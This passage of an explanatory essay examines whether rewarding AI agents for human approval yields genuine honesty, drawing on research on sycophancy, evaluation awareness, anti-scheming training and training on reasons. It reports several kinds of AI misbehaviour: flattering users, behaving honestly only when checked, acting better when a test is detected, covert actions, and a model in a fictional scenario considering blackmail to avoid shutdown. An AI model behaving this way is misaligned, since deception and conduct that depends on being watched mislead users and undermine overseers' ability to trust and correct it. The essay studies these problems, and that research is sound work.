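The scheme has two weaknesses, which Demski also noted. An agent considers far too many plans for a person to inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for her, and the substitute may differ from her. The substitute also can't sensibly judge a plan in physics or engineering that the person wouldn't understand.

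A commenter on Byrnes's essay added that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes replied that he was offering a case study, not a plan. He thinks some people act from their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. This makes it plausible that approval can lead to a motive that no longer depends on getting approval. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a fanatic who is wrong about what is good can also defy everyone he loves.

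### Whether restraint depends on the chance of getting caught

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers whether a very powerful AI with Approval Reward would stay honest. He writes the discussion as an argument between his pessimistic and optimistic sides.

The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is possible, if not very likely. A superintelligent AI might devise lies that nobody could detect, and then nothing would deter it from telling them. On this view, approval keeps people honest because they have similar amounts of power and can expose each other. In terms of the worked example, the pessimist thinks the inner penalty is just an exaggerated estimate of p, which will shrink as the agent learns that p is zero.

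The optimist replies that Byrnes fears falling short of his picture of himself as honest and correct, rather than exposure. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. When he is sure he is right, disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him, although he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him.

This is a good reason to think that Byrnes isn't simply avoiding disapproval. It is weaker evidence that he identifies with honesty, because a man who needs to see himself as honest to respect himself would report the same things. The evidence also comes from one person's introspection, as he knows.

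The pessimist then argues that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and real disgrace, since people tend to start behaving badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who Byrnes thinks stayed fairly sane and humble through some 30 years in power in Singapore, and suggests that designers might remove an AI's need for such contact.

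That may be difficult because of what Byrnes calls the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose designers label examples of honesty and dishonesty, and the agent learns to find one attractive and the other repellent. If they keep updating its reactions, it will eventually reach unfamiliar situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant by honesty. If they stop, the agent's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes leans towards continued updating, mainly because people already live that way.

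Byrnes concludes that some motives based on pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

### Why an agent might learn to seem honest first

Byrnes uses a wine enthusiast called Bob to describe two ways of coming to take pride in something. In the "person-first" way, Bob takes up wine because people he admires think highly of wine connoisseurs, and he feels proud of it. In the "desire-first" way, Bob loves the taste of wine first. He is drawn to people who talk about it well, comes to admire them, and is then proud to be like them.

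A developer who wants an honest agent might try the person-first route by making the agent admire Hugh. Byrnes points out that the developer can choose whom the agent admires more easily than what it learns to do for his approval. Hugh may sometimes approve of an honest answer and sometimes of a clever or comforting one. These occasions have only Hugh's expressed approval in common, so Byrnes expects the agent to learn to make a good impression on Hugh, and to lie when that works.

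Byrnes doubts that the agent would learn honesty first and deception later, an order that would let its developers stop the training in between. For an agent that learns by prediction, knowing how it comes across is immediately useful because it helps the agent predict what Hugh will do next. Whether its statement was true may make no difference to his reaction, so coming across as honest should be easier to learn than honesty.

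This is plausible, but training could also go differently. Beginners usually lie badly, so Rosa may see through most of the agent's early flattery. If she does, honest reports will earn more approval at first, and flattery will earn more only once the agent is skilled enough to bring p below 0.2. Before then, the agent could behave honestly for a long time. Byrnes could answer that it might spend that time learning that honest reports make a good impression, and so would flatter as soon as flattery made a better one. Since the agent would behave honestly during that time either way, an experimenter would need to interrupt training at different stages and change what earns approval to find out what it had learned.

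Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. He suggests giving an agent an aversion to confusion and a delight in understanding, hoping it will come to admire people who explain things clearly and take pride in doing so itself. He believes this is roughly how he became honest. He doesn't know exactly how the last step works in people, and he calls the resulting design his favourite plan, though he expects it to fail.

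He also expects an agent that wants to be helpful to become sycophantic if it seeks immediate approval, saying what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or useful, and to brainwash users if it seeks approval in the long run. Even an agent that takes pride in being helpful might flatter Rosa, because most people don't think it kind to keep pressing someone who disagrees. The problem would be the common understanding of helpfulness, which the agent had taken on as its own.

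### Whether such a reward produces introjection at best

These considerations suggest a general argument:

1. People can approve only of what they notice, so approval tracks appearances.
2. In humans, approval that depends on behaviour produces introjection.
3. A learning agent is like a human in the relevant way.
4. An approval-based reward will therefore produce introjection at best, and otherwise an agent that merely plans for approval.

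In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) defend in detail something close to the first premise. They imagine an agent that handles a client's email and must never disclose private messages. One version always follows this rule, while another discloses messages when that would close a deal and nobody will notice. The two behave alike and earn the same reward whenever a violation would be noticed. When a violation escapes notice during training, the second version closes the deal and earns more.

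Suppose Rosa checks half of the reports thoroughly and the agent can tell which half. An agent that is always honest earns 0.6 per report. An agent that is honest when she will check and flatters her otherwise earns 0.6 on the checked reports and 1 on the rest, for an average of 0.8. A detection rate of one half therefore protects her only if the agent can't predict which reports she will check.

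An earlier paper, *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026), states the point about evidence formally. If two agents behave identically whenever someone scores them, no training signal based on those scores can distinguish them. Testing them in secret doesn't help, because the tester is still scoring their behaviour.

The agent may still come to care about more than appearances. Baum and colleagues say that when the data fit both unconditional honesty and honesty only when someone is looking, the outcome depends on the learning method's biases. A bias towards simplicity favours unconditional honesty, because the agent never has to work out whether anyone is looking. A bias towards reusing existing abilities favours conditional honesty if the agent can already recognize when someone is looking. They don't say which bias is stronger.

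People can also base their approval on more than first impressions. Rosa could wait a year and rate the report by whether the café made money. This ties approval more closely to the truth, but it gives a capable agent a reason to influence how she sees the results. The first premise is therefore true of much approval, though how far it holds depends on how well people check.

Research on parents' conditional regard gives the second premise some support, but the conclusion "introjection at best" requires that conditional approval never lead to identification. Most people grew up with plenty of conditional approval and still hold values they endorse. Praise can also come with reasons, and according to self-determination theory, reasons should favour identification.

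An agent can also receive reasons, for instance in documents that explain a norm. Baum and colleagues accept that training an agent to imitate such documents does not penalize violations, but they add that the documents can't show how the agent will behave when no one is watching. If an agent came to value honesty after training on both explanations and approval, it would be hard to tell which was the cause.

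The third premise is the most doubtful. Conditional regard is supposed to affect a child by setting her needs against each other. The agent in the grid had no such conflict and simply lost a habit when its numerical rewards stopped. Turner's argument is another reason for caution, because under some training methods the reward shapes an agent without becoming something the agent wants. Such an agent could come to value honesty, or something its designers never thought of, without going through a stage like introjection.

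Agents that learn from human language may be closer to people, but approval could affect them differently. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats a sanction as communication, not a number. On this account, an agent that hears or remembers that someone was criticized for lying becomes more likely to act honestly in similar situations, whether it was the one criticized or a bystander. Approval then teaches the agent what people count as normal, and may not make it want approval. But an earlier version of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), suggests that human norm-following may depend on a learned "sense of should", which people feel as anxiety about violating others' expectations. That is much like introjection, and an agent that imitates people might imitate it too.

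The argument therefore doesn't establish its conclusion, but its first premise supports a weaker one, that good behaviour under an approval-based reward is poor evidence of identification. This is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the agent when nobody is checking.

Baum and colleagues would find even the agent that values honesty unsatisfactory. They argue that a reward can teach a norm only as one consideration, which a large enough gain outweighs. If undetected flattery earned 2, the third agent would flatter Rosa, because its honest report is worth only 1.8. For some norms, such as those against fraud, they want the agent to disregard the gain entirely. This is a stricter requirement than identification, since a person can believe in exercise and still miss a run to go to her sister's wedding. For such norms, they recommend designing the system so that the agent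 has no way to break them.

### Identification without needs

An agent may have none of the three needs that self-determination theory uses to explain internalization. If so, one could conclude that it can't identify with anything, especially if one accepts Soenens and Vansteenkiste's view that the self depends on satisfying those needs.

Engineers can give an agent something like needs. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes agents whose rewards depend on their internal state, just as food is more rewarding to a hungry animal. But such a need resembles hunger more than autonomy, because an agent could maintain its energy without examining a rule that someone had given it.

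A better reason to think that needs aren't essential is that the theory uses them only to explain how people reach identified regulation, not to define it. An agent might reach that state by another route, just as a person can get vitamin C from a tablet instead of an orange.

Identification is harder to explain without endorsement. A person who identifies with a rule could have rejected it, and she can tell the difference between accepting a rule and merely feeling pressure to follow it. On Byrnes's account, an agent without Approval Reward has little use for this distinction, since it approves of its desires simply because they help it get what it wants. Its only inner struggles would be ordinary conflicts between goals. Such an agent couldn't introject a rule in the full human sense, because no part of it would object to the rule. Calling its values identified would then mean less than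 it does for a person, because a person could have been at odds with her values.

A more modest requirement is that the agent act for the purpose of a rule, not just to repeat the act that earned approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built a second set of grids in which a boulder blocks another player's path. The agent earned a reward when the other player reached its goal, and learned to move the boulder. They point out that a human caregiver might more naturally praise the agent as soon as it moved the boulder, which would teach it to treat moving boulders as the goal. Researchers could test for this by placing the boulder where it blocks nobody, since an agent that values the other player's success should leave it there.

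## Evidence from language models trained on approval

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on people's ratings of their answers. This makes the models the closest existing example of agents rewarded for approval. When they flatter users, or behave better because they detect that they are being tested, their behaviour resembles external regulation in people. Training them on the reasons for a rule produces behaviour closer to identified regulation. Both comparisons are loose, mainly because the models learn from human writing before anyone rates their answers.

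### How ratings become a reward

Developers usually train a language model in three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Researchers call the result a base model.
2. It learns to imitate example answers to users' requests, which come from people or from other models. This stage is supervised fine-tuning.
3. It goes through reinforcement learning, with a score for each of its own answers as the reward.

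Training first uses approval at the third stage, when raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Some developers leave out the reward model and adjust the language model directly towards the preferred answers. Both methods are forms of preference training.

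A rater's choice does not include the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a paper on learning principles from people's reasons, points out that a single choice could rest on several unrelated or conflicting reasons. For example, a rater who prefers the honest report on Rosa's café may value honesty or may just find that report easier to read.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number β represents how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If all flattering answers earn one reward and all honest answers another, this gives:

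odds of flattery after training = odds before × e^(β × (reward for flattery − reward for honesty))

In a standard reward model, the reward for flattery minus the reward for honesty equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers flattery. Suppose a base model flatters Rosa 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) and raters prefer flattery in three out of four comparisons (odds of 3 to 1). If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 3, and the model flatters her 43% of the time. If β is 2, training multiplies the odds by 9, and the model flatters her 69% of the time. If raters preferred honesty by the same margin, flattery would fall to 8% when β is 1 and 3% when β is 2.

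In this account, approval strengthens or weakens tendencies that a model already has. A model that never flattered anyone would not start flattering people, because a ninefold increase from zero is still zero.

### Sycophancy

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of task. In existing preference data, human raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably contribute to sycophancy.

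In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, it isn't possible to tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

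Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it after a trial with a small number of users went well. Such a trial is a poor check on a reward based on users' approval, because people who enjoy flattery will favor it in both training and the trial.

Newer models are still sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their actions.

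Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real use. The company sampled a million conversations with its model Claude and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's advice and 9% when they didn't.

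Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships, with another copy of Claude grading the answers against the company's written principles. In a test that continued real conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic notes that much else changed between the two models. The improvement fits Shapira and colleagues' account, which would predict less sycophancy when the approver dislikes flattery, but it doesn't show whether the model values frankness or has only learned what this grader likes.

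### Where sycophancy comes from

If approval caused sycophancy, sycophancy should mostly appear during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows how often each copy gave up a correct answer when a user disputed it, agreed with a user's stated opinion, or was sycophantic about personal matters, for instance by validating the user's feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

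| Behaviour | Model | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
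| Sycophantic about personal matters | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was present before this training. The largest later increase was in how often OLMo 3 agreed with opinions. It came during a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check, so approval is unlikely to explain it.

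This is good evidence that preference training is not the only cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out a role for approval. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the fine-tuning examples came from larger commercial models, which had gone through preference training. The small models may therefore have copied sycophancy that approval had encouraged in the larger ones, without necessarily seeking anyone's approval themselves.

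Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that researchers have been using "sycophancy" for two different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 copies of models from five families. Every base model was already more likely to choose an answer if someone had suggested it in the question, and the effect was stronger for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. Further training largely preserved this ranking of sources.

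The second behaviour is giving up a stated answer when the user objects. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training gave up more correct answers than its base model did, even when the two were equally certain. The released models gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers on the 20% of questions where they had been most certain.

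Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models often gave up correct answers. The difference may come from the objections used. Yang and colleagues' objections escalated to include justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues' objection offered no argument.

Yao and colleagues' experiment is similar to Erik's approval test because the user disapproves but gives no new reason. If a model treated the objection as evidence, it should change its uncertain answers much more often than its certain ones. When the user named a particular wrong answer, three of the model families switched from certain answers almost as often as from uncertain ones. This looks like external regulation because the answer depends on how the person present reacts.

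Imitation could explain the same result. If the fine-tuning examples include many assistants who apologise when a user objects, a model may continue that pattern without predicting anyone's approval. A model might also treat every objection as a sign of a mistake because it is bad at checking its own work. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that the word "sycophancy" assumes a human motive, since it traditionally means insincere flattery for personal gain. The experiments measure agreement but do not establish whether any such motive is behind it.

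### Behaviour under test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also resemble someone with external regulation. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between a model mentioning a test unprompted and a model being able to tell tests from real use when asked. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study by Needham and colleagues, in which leading models did better than chance at telling tests from real use but worse than a simple human baseline.

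The most direct evidence that this recognition affects behaviour comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI models to reason from written principles against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting task-relevant information. In a wide range of tests unlike the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% before the training to 0.4% afterwards.

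But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how Schoen and colleagues added or removed such reasoning and found that models took covert actions less often when it was present. Some of the drop from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from models getting better at recognizing tests, though the experiment doesn't show how much.

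Other results are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies of models' written reasoning. Aranguri and Bloom found that mentioning a test made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark, while Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect on the models they studied.

Researchers can also tell a model that it is being tested or monitored. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that the bias fell greatly when a sentence in the prompt said it was part of an evaluation. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning hardly changed how often they mentioned hints in their prompts. They mentioned the hints in 21.8% of 1,911 trials with the warning, compared with 20.7% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

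These two experiments measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Mentioning an evaluation may also work as an instruction to be careful, much as pupils check their sums when a teacher mentions a test. That would change behaviour even in a model that was not seeking the tester's approval.

For ordinary use, the best comparison is between tests and real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was much more likely to mention being tested during alignment evaluations, which look for harmful or deceptive tendencies, than during real use. Because the model recognises these tests so often, they are a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

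An agent that plans for approval would behave better when tested, but better behaviour under test is not decisive evidence of such planning. Models are trained on many stories and articles about tests of AI, and may imitate how a well-behaved AI acts in them. An agent with identified values could also change its behaviour during a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. Similarly, a pilot who cares about her passengers can crash a flight simulator on purpose. Identical behaviour in and out of tests does not establish identified values either, because the model may have failed to notice the test or may have an inner penalty that applies everywhere.

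It is also unclear whether training on approval teaches models to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites evidence that models mention tests more after reinforcement learning, even when that training is aimed only at improving their abilities.

### Training on reasons

Autonomy support includes giving a child reasons for a rule, and developers can do something similar with a model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then tested it in fictional scenarios where an AI could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and measured how often it did so.

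| Training examples | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|
| None of the extra examples | 22% |
| An assistant in a similar scenario declines the unethical option | 15% |
| The same, but the assistant also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| An assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to match Anthropic's principles | 19% |

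Training the model on thousands of examples of good behaviour helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons to the examples helped much more. The advice dataset worked best for its size, although in its examples the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on examples close to the test reduced unethical choices on the test but didn't improve behaviour much elsewhere.

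Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used in preference training. This worked even less well than selecting examples where the assistant had declined the unethical option. They think the reward model was poor at evaluating behaviour in such scenarios. The result is a small piece of evidence that learned approval can be an unreliable guide in unfamiliar situations.

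However, most of these experiments don't compare reasons with rewards. In each row of the table, the model learned by imitating text, and the texts differed in whether they contained good reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues say they saw similar effects when they used the same scenarios in reinforcement learning, but they don't give separate figures for those runs.

Another experiment isolates the role of reasons more clearly. Researchers at Anthropic gave two copies of a model documents that explained the same cheese preferences, in one case by affordability and in the other by pro-American values. Both copies then learned from identical examples of those preferences, but each extended them to new cases according to the value it had read about. The examples alone therefore couldn't have caused the difference.

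This is the closest any of these results comes to identified regulation, because the reason behind the preferences determined how the models extended them.

Smaller studies support the same conclusion. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that explaining a behaviour helped it carry over in three small test cases, including putting final answers in a box. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason about written principles and tested them on principles absent from their training. The trained models' answers won between 66.8% and 86.9% of comparisons with answers from models that were only prompted to reflect.

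In the same study, the trained models refused about as often as before when faced with attempts to provoke harmful answers, but more of their refusals cited a principle and offered an explanation. A model's reasons therefore need careful interpretation, because its explanations can improve without any clear change in how often it refuses.

Even good reasoning may resemble introjection. After training on the advice examples, one Claude model considered blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, but rejected the idea. Its stated reasons included the harm to the engineer's privacy and a wish to be "the kind of AI system that deserves trust and deployment". In a person, we might read the second reason as a concern with being worthy, which is the approach form of introjection. The experiment doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

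Examples with reasons may also work better simply because they give the model a more detailed character to imitate. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in unfamiliar scenarios, the model falls back on what it learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. A person who identifies with honesty should remain honest under a different name, so this result fits imitation of a character better than identification.

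Behaviours can also spread without reasons. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes research on emergent misalignment, in which models trained to misbehave in one narrow setting start misbehaving in others. Wide spread alone is therefore weak evidence of identification. The cheese experiment is more informative because it shows that the same behaviour spreads differently depending on the reasons behind it.

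### Applying the distinction to current models

An agent that learned mainly from reward would have to discover flattery by trying it, but language models have already read many examples of flattery, guilt, pride and principled refusal. When a language model acts as if it were ashamed, it may be imitating shame, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what approval would produce in an agent that hadn't read such examples. Likewise, if a language model learns good values from a written explanation, it doesn't follow that other kinds of agent could.

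Asking models about their motives would not settle the matter. A model can answer a questionnaire about guilt and importance by imitating people who have answered similar ones. Its ratings could even follow the order Ryan and Connell found in schoolchildren, because the human answers it learned from follow it. Preference training may also favour answers that sound conscientious.

Models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable too. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, models that were not given the warning about monitoring mentioned the hints in only 20.7% of their explanations. When researchers asked afterwards whether they had seen the hints, the models said yes 99.4% of the time. The low rate of mention suggests that explanations leave out things the models noticed, but the 99.4% figure is hard to interpret because a sycophantic model might say yes to almost any such question.

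Researchers have begun to apply psychological theories to motivation in language models. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites self-determination theory alongside theories of goal-setting and self-control. But there seems to be no validated measure of whether a model's regulation is external, introjected or identified. To validate one, researchers would need to test whether it distinguishes between models whose type of regulation they already know, perhaps because they deliberately built in an inner penalty or a value.
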